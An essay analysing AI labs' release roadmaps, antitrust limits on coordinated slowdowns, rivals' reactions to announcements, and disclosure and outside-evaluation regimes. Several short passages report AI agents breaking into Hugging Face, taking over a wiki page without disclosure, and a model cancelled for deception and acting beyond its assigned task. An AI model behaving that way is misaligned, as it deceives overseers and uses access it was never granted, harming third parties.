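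Both companies have good commercial reasons to publish. A customer building a data centre has to arrange power and cooling years before the chips arrive, and may choose a supplier based on its future products. Prickett Morgan (2026) describes AMD's motive as commercial in the title *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money*. The schedules could also affect racing between AI labs. Every lab knows when stronger chips are due and that its competitors can buy them too, so a lab that waited a year would expect to face rivals with better hardware.

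### When an announcement becomes coordination

Competition law limits how far companies can align their plans, even in public. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. In *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016), the European Commission was concerned about a series of public announcements.

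Between 2009 and 2015, fourteen shipping companies regularly announced that they would raise their prices on routes between Asia and Europe. One company would name an amount and a date, and others would follow with similar ones. These are five of the fourteen announcements from a round in autumn 2012.

| Company | Announced | Increase per 20-foot container | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOCL | 26 September | $525 | 1 November |
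| Hapag-Lloyd | 28 September | $500 | 1 November |
| NYK | 1 October | $550 | 1 November |
| Maersk | 2 October | $500 | 1 November |
| MOL | 25 October | $500 | 1 November |

There were between seven and twelve rounds a year. The companies never announced a price cut, although prices were often falling.

A shipping company that raised its price without announcing it first would lose customers if no competitor followed. If it announced the increase several weeks ahead, it could see whether competitors would follow, and cancel or postpone the increase if too few did. The Commission worried that this let the companies test a higher price without risk. It also thought customers learned little from the announcements, because they gave only the increase, not the full price, and the companies could change their minds.

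The companies denied breaking the law but promised to stop announcing only the amount of a price increase. Any prices they published would include the five main charges, which make up about 90 percent of the total, and would appear no more than 31 days before taking effect. The companies could then charge less than the published price but not more. The Commission made these promises binding for three years.

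The European Commission did not decide whether the container shipping companies had broken the law, and it found no evidence of an agreement between them. The case is therefore better evidence of the Commission's concerns than of what a court would forbid. In the 1993 Woodpulp case, the EU's highest court had ruled that producers' regular price announcements were not in themselves illegal. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) calls the shipping case a significant departure from that ruling.

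The Commission relied on its 2011 guidelines, which it replaced in 2023. Under those guidelines, a company's genuinely public announcement would not normally be a concerted practice, but it might become part of one if competitors answered with public announcements. The Commission was most suspicious of information about future intentions, because it makes companies less uncertain about what their competitors will do. Companies could still defend a restriction of competition by showing that it produced benefits such as technical progress, that consumers received a fair share of those benefits, and that it went no further than necessary and did not eliminate competition.

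By these standards, an AI lab takes little legal risk by announcing a release date. Customers can use the date to plan, and an earlier release usually means more competition. A statement that the lab might delay a model if others delayed theirs is closer to what the shipping companies did. It is conditional, the lab can withdraw it, and competitors learn more from it than customers do.

The binding price limit in the shipping case resembles a lab's promise to release a model by a certain date. A company that promises to charge no more than $1,500 can still charge less, and a lab that promises to release a model by 1 June can still release it in March. Both promises protect customers without restraining competition. A promise not to release a model before a certain date could slow a race, but it looks much more like a restriction on output.

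### "We will slow if others do"

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that others could verify. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examined how American law would treat such a plan.

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds of agreement as automatically illegal (illegal per se), such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause this way.

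The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but still works like a joint restriction |
| The labs sign a pausing agreement | High risk, possibly illegal per se |
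| A law requires the pause | The problem largely disappears |

The features that would make a pause work also make it look illegal. Labs would have to commit to the pause, notify one another, check compliance and penalise cheating, much as members of a cartel do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts because each firm slows only while its rival does, which is close to a textbook description of collusion.

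Safety might not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good for the public. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mainly on outsiders. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, claims for triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

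Anthropic's statement is not an agreement, but a company can face legal action in the United States for proposing one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an "invitation to collude" even if the competitor ignores it. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had explained on a public call with investors how the company would raise prices, and warned that it would return to a price war if its rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The company settled the case.

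Anthropic's statement was conditional and public, like Valassis's, but the differences probably matter more. Valassis described specific pricing plans, whereas Anthropic named no model or date. American law also generally allows companies to ask the government for rules that would restrict competition. A lab would take a much greater risk by offering to hold back its October model until January if a named competitor did the same. Rivals could act on that offer more easily, and a regulator could more easily call it an invitation to collude.

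### A lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, voiced agreement that day. Six days later, four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported. The customers argued that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of AI subscriptions.

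*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the customers did not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. They cited a July statement as early evidence of coordination. The statement, signed by senior staff at several labs, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The staff presented that pressure as a reason for government action.

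The sequence resembles a round of shipping announcements, but the shipping companies gave amounts and dates. The four executives supported only a general idea, so each would find it hard to know what the others had promised. The customers may also struggle to prove they lost anything, since OpenAI, for one, released another model in October. Even a weak case could make executives more careful about answering one another in public.

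### What authorities and labs want

Amodei had expected legal trouble, and in the September essay he asked the government to issue a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulations and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar accusation from the administration. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, had called it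 "a blessing" that the labs overtake one another weekly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that the EU's top competition official also sees competition as a protection against the risks of AI. A senior American official quoted in the same article was more open to safety collaborations, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about them before judging them.

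Clearer guidance is more likely than an exemption. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors, which the Mercatus Center welcomed as timely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the work was still under way in July and that the last guidelines dated from 2000. Most of the competition experts quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. Such a letter would help labs with a specific proposal, but it would not stop customers or states from suing.

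Legislation is another possibility. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks, while *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the labs' request for an exemption as a ruse. A law requiring labs to slow down, as Amodei has since proposed, would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because labs would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring with each other.

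A 1980s law gave limited legal protection to registered research consortia such as the chip industry's SEMATECH, and Flamm credits the law with allowing the industry's roadmap to flourish. AI labs might be able to use the same law for joint safety research. It would be a poor fit for an agreement to pause, since Congress wrote it to encourage competitors to do research together.

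## What AI labs announced and how their rivals responded

The most direct evidence on AI roadmaps comes from how labs responded to competitors' announcements. Most of the well-documented cases involve OpenAI, either as the announcer or as the lab responding. Only some of the announcements were roadmaps, but the others, which were releases, warnings or rumours, help show what kind of news prompts a lab to respond.

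### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

On 12 February 2025, Altman promised GPT-4.5 in "weeks" and GPT-5 in "months". According to the text of his announcement preserved by Willison, GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model to answer without first reasoning step by step. GPT-5 would incorporate o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI would no longer release separately.

On 4 April Altman announced a "change of plans". OpenAI would release o3 after all, along with a smaller model called o4-mini, and GPT-5 would come later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* quotes his three reasons: OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than expected, combining its systems was harder than expected, and it wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* links the last reason to recent outages after millions of people signed up to try ChatGPT's new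 image generator.

| What OpenAI said | Date of statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 in "weeks" | 12 February 2025 | Released after 15 days |
| GPT-5 in "months" | 12 February 2025 | Released after almost six months |
| No separate release of o3 | 12 February 2025 | Released separately on 16 April |
| o3 and o4-mini "probably in a couple of weeks" | 4 April 2025 | Released after 12 days |
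| GPT-5 "in a few months" | 4 April 2025 | Released after four months |

OpenAI met all these dates, but they were so loose that they were easy to meet. Rivals could learn more from the planned order of releases, which OpenAI abandoned after seven weeks. A competitor that stopped preparing for o3 because of the February plan would have made a mistake.

Two competitors launched models in the 15 days between Altman's post and GPT-4.5. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 3 on 17 February, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. The preemption model predicts such launches, but nobody can build a frontier model in the 12 days between the post and the later release, so the post at most hastened launches that were already close. American labs had another reason to hurry after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, in January.

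### Dates at other labs

xAI missed its own schedule for Grok 3, which Musk had said in July 2024 would arrive at the end of that year. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model, in April 2025 and then postponed its release. Google released Gemini Ultra on schedule in February 2024, having promised it in December 2023 for early the next year.

xAI and Meta had announced their models before they finished training them, whereas Google could already publish test results for Gemini Ultra. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but it would make sense for rivals to trust a date more when the lab can show them a working model.

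A lab can get a reputation for lateness without promising a release date, as DeepSeek did with R2. News reports in early 2025 suggested that R2 would arrive by May, though DeepSeek had not announced a date, and it didn't arrive by then.

### The automated research intern

OpenAI set more precise goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented them as what the company expected to achieve. Altman was more cautious on the same October 2025 livestream, saying "we think it is plausible", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

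On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and graded the result.

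OpenAI published some evidence. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. But a human had to intervene at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' work. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, but the answer might have been different under a stricter one.

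OpenAI therefore met its date, though the evidence is mostly its own account. OpenAI could also have easily excused a failure, since Altman had only called the goal plausible. Rivals have little reason to treat the success as strong evidence that OpenAI will meet the 2028 goal, which is much harder.

It is difficult to tell how rivals responded to these goals. A lab that took them seriously would probably put more computing power into automating its own research, but outsiders rarely see such decisions. Anthropic's engineers also use its models to build newer ones, but a lab would want to do that whatever OpenAI announced.

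### Code red

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead on many tests. Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, and OpenAI delayed several projects, including advertising, to concentrate on ChatGPT. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier, as Goldman (2025) recalled in Fortune. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

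Accounts differ on whether Google's release hastened GPT-5.2. The Verge reported, and Techyes repeated, that OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December but moved the date forward because of competition. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red was the reason for the date. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Simo said the code red had helped with the release, but that the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months.

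The two accounts are compatible on most points. OpenAI's customers had tested GPT-5.2 for several weeks before the launch, so OpenAI must have built it before the memo. But OpenAI could still have brought the launch forward. If it had planned to release GPT-5.2 by the end of December, Google's release moved the launch up by 20 days at most.

Even a few days can matter if a lab would have used them to improve the model. Aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* repeats a report that some OpenAI employees had asked for a delay to do this. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Gemini 3 did less damage than Altman had feared.

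OpenAI seems to have hurried after Google had already launched, probably because it was worried about losing users. In Qi's version of the preemption model, a lab that can no longer be first takes its time. Preemption models may therefore underestimate how much racing happens after a release.

OpenAI's code red was a response to a product people could already use, so it can't show how the company would have reacted to a roadmap. If Google had announced Gemini 3's release date months earlier, OpenAI might have prepared more calmly, or it might have tried to launch GPT-5.2 first.

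### The Mythos warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use. Google was one of the partners, so a direct competitor could learn about the model by using it.

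The warning also contained a rough roadmap. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but wanted to offer models of similar ability once it had better safeguards. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less dangerous model. It gave no date for a wider release, but released a safer version of Mythos in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

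A week after the warning, OpenAI expanded its own programme for cybersecurity workers from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described this as, in effect, a direct response to Anthropic.

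OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not mention Anthropic. It traces the programme to February and presents the expansion as preparation for stronger models due over the next few months. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-5.5, later in April and announced a cybersecurity version in May in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

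A week seems too short for OpenAI to have planned all this from scratch, but VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026) dates the leak of Anthropic's plans to about two weeks before the warning. That would have given OpenAI about three weeks, which might be enough to retrain an existing model and bring forward an expansion already under way. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* concludes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's schedule. It also notes that Altman dismissed Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing", so he may not have believed the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed.

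If OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, it did so mainly by giving more people access. Wider access could help any attackers who get through OpenAI's identity checks, but it could also help defenders find flaws sooner. Ding's model doesn't easily account for either effect, because the rival's only choice in it is whether to hurry its research.

### A rumour about mathematics

The clearest reaction to a competitor's progress followed a rumour. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. That day they began testing their newest internal model on all the problems still open, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

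The researchers gave different versions of each problem to different groups of AI agents. One group solved a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Verifying the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

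Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's work on the solution cost millions of dollars. Altman acknowledged that it followed rumours about Anthropic's models: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The rumours were wrong about which problem had been solved. OpenAI later traced them to work by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a different version of the problem, about fluids without friction. OpenAI learned that they had not solved Navier–Stokes only after it had finished its own proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster also hurried, publishing write-ups that they would have preferred to spend weeks improving.

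OpenAI also attributes its effort to a sudden improvement in its internal model, so it might have tried the problems eventually without hearing a rumour, but it probably would not have started that day or spent so much. OpenAI named the rumour as the trigger, which is much better evidence of cause than the timing of GPT-5.4-Cyber.

The speed of OpenAI's response matters for roadmaps. A lab may need months to train a model to compete with a rival's, but it can direct an existing model at a new problem within hours. As AI does more of the research, labs may be able to act on news of a competitor's progress before it is confirmed. Prompt, accurate disclosure could then prevent some wasted effort, though it might also start a race that a rumour would not.

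The effort did not obviously reduce safety testing. OpenAI reported using the same monitoring and isolation as in its other frontier model tests. The episode was a race in computing power and speed, mostly for prestige.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, four days after OpenAI published the proof. The proof may have contributed to his call by showing how quickly AI was advancing, but Axios notes that Anthropic had already called for a global pause in June. OpenAI had also just faced criticism over its safety record. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

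### Astra, delayed and then withheld

OpenAI also announced that it was slowing down when it announced restrictions on Astra on 7 August 2026. Rivals learned that the model might be late, which could have let them relax, but they also learned that it was unusually capable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later.

OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks that summer, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. According to OpenAI, training also began that day on the internal model that solved Navier–Stokes eight days later. A rival would have been wrong to take the earlier pause as a sign of lasting restraint.

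On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, blamed the model's high levels of deception and its tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

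The cancellation makes OpenAI's promise three weeks earlier to slow or stop unsafe work somewhat more credible. Giving up a flagship release means losing sales, so the decision is better evidence of restraint than the promise was. However, OpenAI continued to compete. Its list of releases shows that it launched GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, describing it as almost as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price.

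The October date became widely known only when the Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation, so OpenAI had no public promise to break. If it had announced the date in August, customers might have been waiting for the model and investors might have treated the cancellation as a failure. Publishing a firm release date could make it harder for a lab to act on bad safety results.

Rivals could have used the gap in October to test their own models for longer, or to launch while OpenAI had no new flagship. To tell which they did, an outsider would need to know the launch dates they had planned before OpenAI's cancellation.

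### How often labs release models

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts major frontier releases by five labs. It includes new flagship models and major versions but not smaller updates.

| Lab | Releases from January 2023 to June 2026 | Releases in the last 12 of those months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

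Over the whole period, Anthropic's yearly rate of major releases roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. Google's was flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026. These counts depend on what qualifies as a major release, and a lab can raise its count by splitting one advance into two models.

Racing is one explanation for the faster pace. SwiftAlerts suggests another, that AI tools are helping Anthropic and OpenAI build their next models sooner. It also mentions larger budgets, better management and a simple decision to release more often. The data are not enough to separate these causes or to show whether labs that publish more plans speed up more.

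Launches often seem to come in clusters, like the one in November 2025 that Qi pointed to. In July 2026, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI launched models in the same week, according to Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI push new AI models* (2026).

But clusters can also occur by chance. The five labs in the table made 17 releases in a year. If those releases had fallen on random days, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one calendar month had four or more, and about a 20% chance that at least one calendar week had three or more. Including SpaceXAI or counting smaller updates would make chance clusters more common. The two examples are therefore weak evidence that labs time their launches around one another.

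A better test would preserve each lab's usual gaps between releases but shift its calendar by a random number of days. A researcher could repeat this thousands of times and check how often the simulated launches were as clustered as the real ones. If the real launches were unusually clustered, the researcher would still have to rule out common causes, such as labs receiving new Nvidia chips at about the same time or all preferring to launch before the end-of-year holidays.

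### Why the timing does not prove the cause

Frontier labs release models so often that a rival's launch will follow most announcements anyway. The other four labs in the table made 12 releases in the year to June 2026. Even if all four had ignored OpenAI, at least one would have released a model within 30 days after about 63 percent of OpenAI's announcements.

The best-known cases are also a biased sample, because journalists are more likely to write about an announcement when a competitor does something dramatic soon afterwards. An announcement that led a rival to spend another month testing its model would probably attract no attention, since nobody outside the company would know the release date had changed.

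The order of events can mislead too. A lab that hears a competitor is about to launch may publish its own plans first to keep customers waiting. The competitor's launch would then look like a response to the announcement, even though the announcement was a response to the planned launch. The Verge reported that OpenAI's planned dates often change because of rivals' announcements and leaks, as well as technical problems and shortages of server capacity. An outsider who sees only the final date can't tell these causes apart.

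### A study that could find the cause

A researcher could start by collecting every dated announcement from the frontier labs and measuring how surprising each one was. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, sometimes cover release dates. If the market's expected date for a model moved from December to September within an hour of an announcement, the announcement contained new information. If the market barely moved, rivals probably learned little. The study should exclude announcements at conferences scheduled months ahead, because rivals can plan for those.

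The next step would be to compare how soon rivals released models after surprising announcements with how soon they released them in similar periods without such announcements. The comparison should account for the time since each rival's last release, because a lab that released a model two weeks ago is unlikely to release another tomorrow, whatever its competitors announce.

Leaks would provide a second comparison. A lab may time an announcement for when a rival is about to move, but it usually can't choose when a leak happens. A leak can also reveal much the same information as an announcement without a public promise from the lab. Comparing how rivals respond to each would help show whether they react to the information or to the promise.

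| After a leak | After an announcement | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals release sooner | Rivals release sooner | They respond to the news itself |
| No change | Rivals release sooner | They respond to the public promise, or to customers who heard it |
| Rivals release sooner | No change | The official version reassures them |
| No change | No change | They already knew, or could not move their dates |

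Claude Mythos could be one case in this study, since Anthropic's plans for it leaked before the announcement. However, leaks are not perfectly random, because employees are more likely to talk about an impressive model and a company may leak a plan on purpose.

The study would also need to separate the effects of rivalry from those of shared news about demand or technology. Doyle and Snyder used strikes at car makers to do this. An AI equivalent might be a fire at one lab's data centre, which would delay that lab without revealing anything about what customers want or which methods work. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra would be a poor substitute because they came with news of the model's hacking abilities.

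A large enough sample might be hard to find. Suppose a lab releases five models a year, which gives it about a 34 percent chance of releasing at least one in any 30 days. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 50 percent, the study would need about 150 cases in which a lab faced a rival's surprise announcement and another 150 in which it did not. If each surprise announcement reached two rivals at the frontier, the first 150 cases would require 75 announcements. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more.

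Internal plans would make the task much easier. If labs gave an outside auditor their planned launch dates and testing schedules each month, the auditor could see directly whether a rival's announcement changed them, and even a dozen cases might be informative. The auditor could also check for responses that don't show up in release dates. For example, a lab might launch on time after cutting its safety tests from eight weeks to four, or keep its schedule but move computing power from safety research to its next model.

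## Which disclosure commitments would steady competition

Disclosure commitments differ in what the lab reveals, who receives it and when, and who checks it, and any of these can change how a rival responds. A lab could disclose its plans without publishing a roadmap by giving an outside auditor its launch dates every month. A June release date might provoke a rival that reads it in January, but it will have no effect on the rival if only a regulator sees it.

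### What labs already have to disclose

Most current rules cover safety practices and finished models rather than plans. California's SB 53, for example, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

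European rules come closer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training ends. A voluntary code of practice adds something like a roadmap, in which signatories estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. The Commission's AI Office sees the whole estimate, but the public may get only a summary without commercial secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

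The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets deadlines for oversight but not for models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Federal legislation could follow, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

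Anthropic also publishes a roadmap for its safety work, introduced in the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The roadmap sets goals for areas such as security and alignment, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. A safety roadmap should provoke less racing than a product roadmap, because a rival gains nothing by releasing a model early to beat a security upgrade. But it can still reveal information about future models, since a lab that plans much stronger protection against theft by the autumn may expect to have a model worth stealing by then.

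Securities law is the strictest about false statements. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq in November (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). In the United States, a company is liable for a materially false statement in its offering documents even if it did not mean to mislead anyone. But once its shares are trading, investors generally cannot win damages over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and warned of the specific risks.

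This liability discourages late releases more than early ones, because investors sue when they lose money. A lab that misses a June release date may see its shares fall and face a lawsuit. If it had instead promised to hold the model back until June and released it in April, its shares might well rise, and investors would have a reason to sue mainly if an accident followed.

| Source | Content | Recipient | Timing | Who checks |
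|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, internal risks | Public, but only the state for internal risks | By release, and about every three months | California's authorities |
| EU AI Act and code | Notice of large models, forecasts of risk tiers | Commission, with some public summaries | Sometimes before training ends | Commission's AI Office |
| White House Accord | Controls and audits | Mainly boards and auditors | From December 2026 | Auditors the companies hire |
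| Anthropic's safety roadmap | Goals for safety work | Public | In advance | Mostly Anthropic |
| Securities filings | Finances, risks, some forecasts | Public | At the offering, then at least quarterly | Regulators and investors |

### Evaluators inside the labs

Rivals could not rely on any of these rules to find out whether a lab was hiding a stronger model. They might be able to rely on embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab with roughly the same access as an employee. This arrangement is modelled on bank supervision.

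In October 2026 Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

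Evaluators could verify a lab's claim without revealing how its models work. For example, METR might confirm every month that a lab had no internal model above an agreed level. Because METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could in principle check that both kept to the same limit without showing either lab the other's research.

The evaluators would have to report often, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model even a few months of secrecy can undermine pacing. Regular reports would also make silence informative. If METR confirmed for six months that a lab was below the limit and then stopped reporting, rivals would guess that the lab had exceeded it.

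Evaluators can also publish findings that encourage racing. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Policymakers need to know that, but it would also help any rival decide how much computing power to put into automating its own research. A statement that a lab is below a limit reveals much less than a measurement.

Outside evaluation still has two weaknesses. The first is that labs can narrow or end voluntary access, and they have not always welcomed compulsory checks. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. The second is technical. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research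 are getting harder to measure. Even an evaluator with full access may therefore not know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators at all frontier companies. Companies would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training as well as releases.

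The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly stronger model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Qi considers a different wait, which delays a release to customers, but both raise the question of when a model counts as finished.

A simple calculation shows how the wait works. If a new model makes research s times as fast, and the lab has to work at the old speed for w days, the next model arrives later by

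w × (1 − 1/s)

| Research speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days | 7 days |
| 25% | 2.8 days | 15 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 37.5 days |

The wait has little effect when models speed up research only slightly, but a much larger effect when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. It therefore most disadvantages the lab whose new model is best at AI research, which reduces the reward for building such a model first.

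Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the combined effect over many models. In simulations by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

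Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's simulations suggest that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, but that keeping up a 14-day wait for years would delay them by weeks.

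These judgements are compatible because six weeks is a large part of one lab's lead over another, even if it hardly changes when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous capability. The lost lead is the better evidence for a rival deciding whether Anthropic is willing to slow down. Amodei said that no safety incident had forced the delay, so Anthropic gave up the time by choice.

But rivals also now know from the announcement that Anthropic's next pretraining run will not start before January, and a lab that wanted to overtake Anthropic could use those six weeks. The start may slip further if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its safety work, which outsiders cannot predict. Anthropic calls its steps experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*), so a rival would be unwise to rely on them for long.

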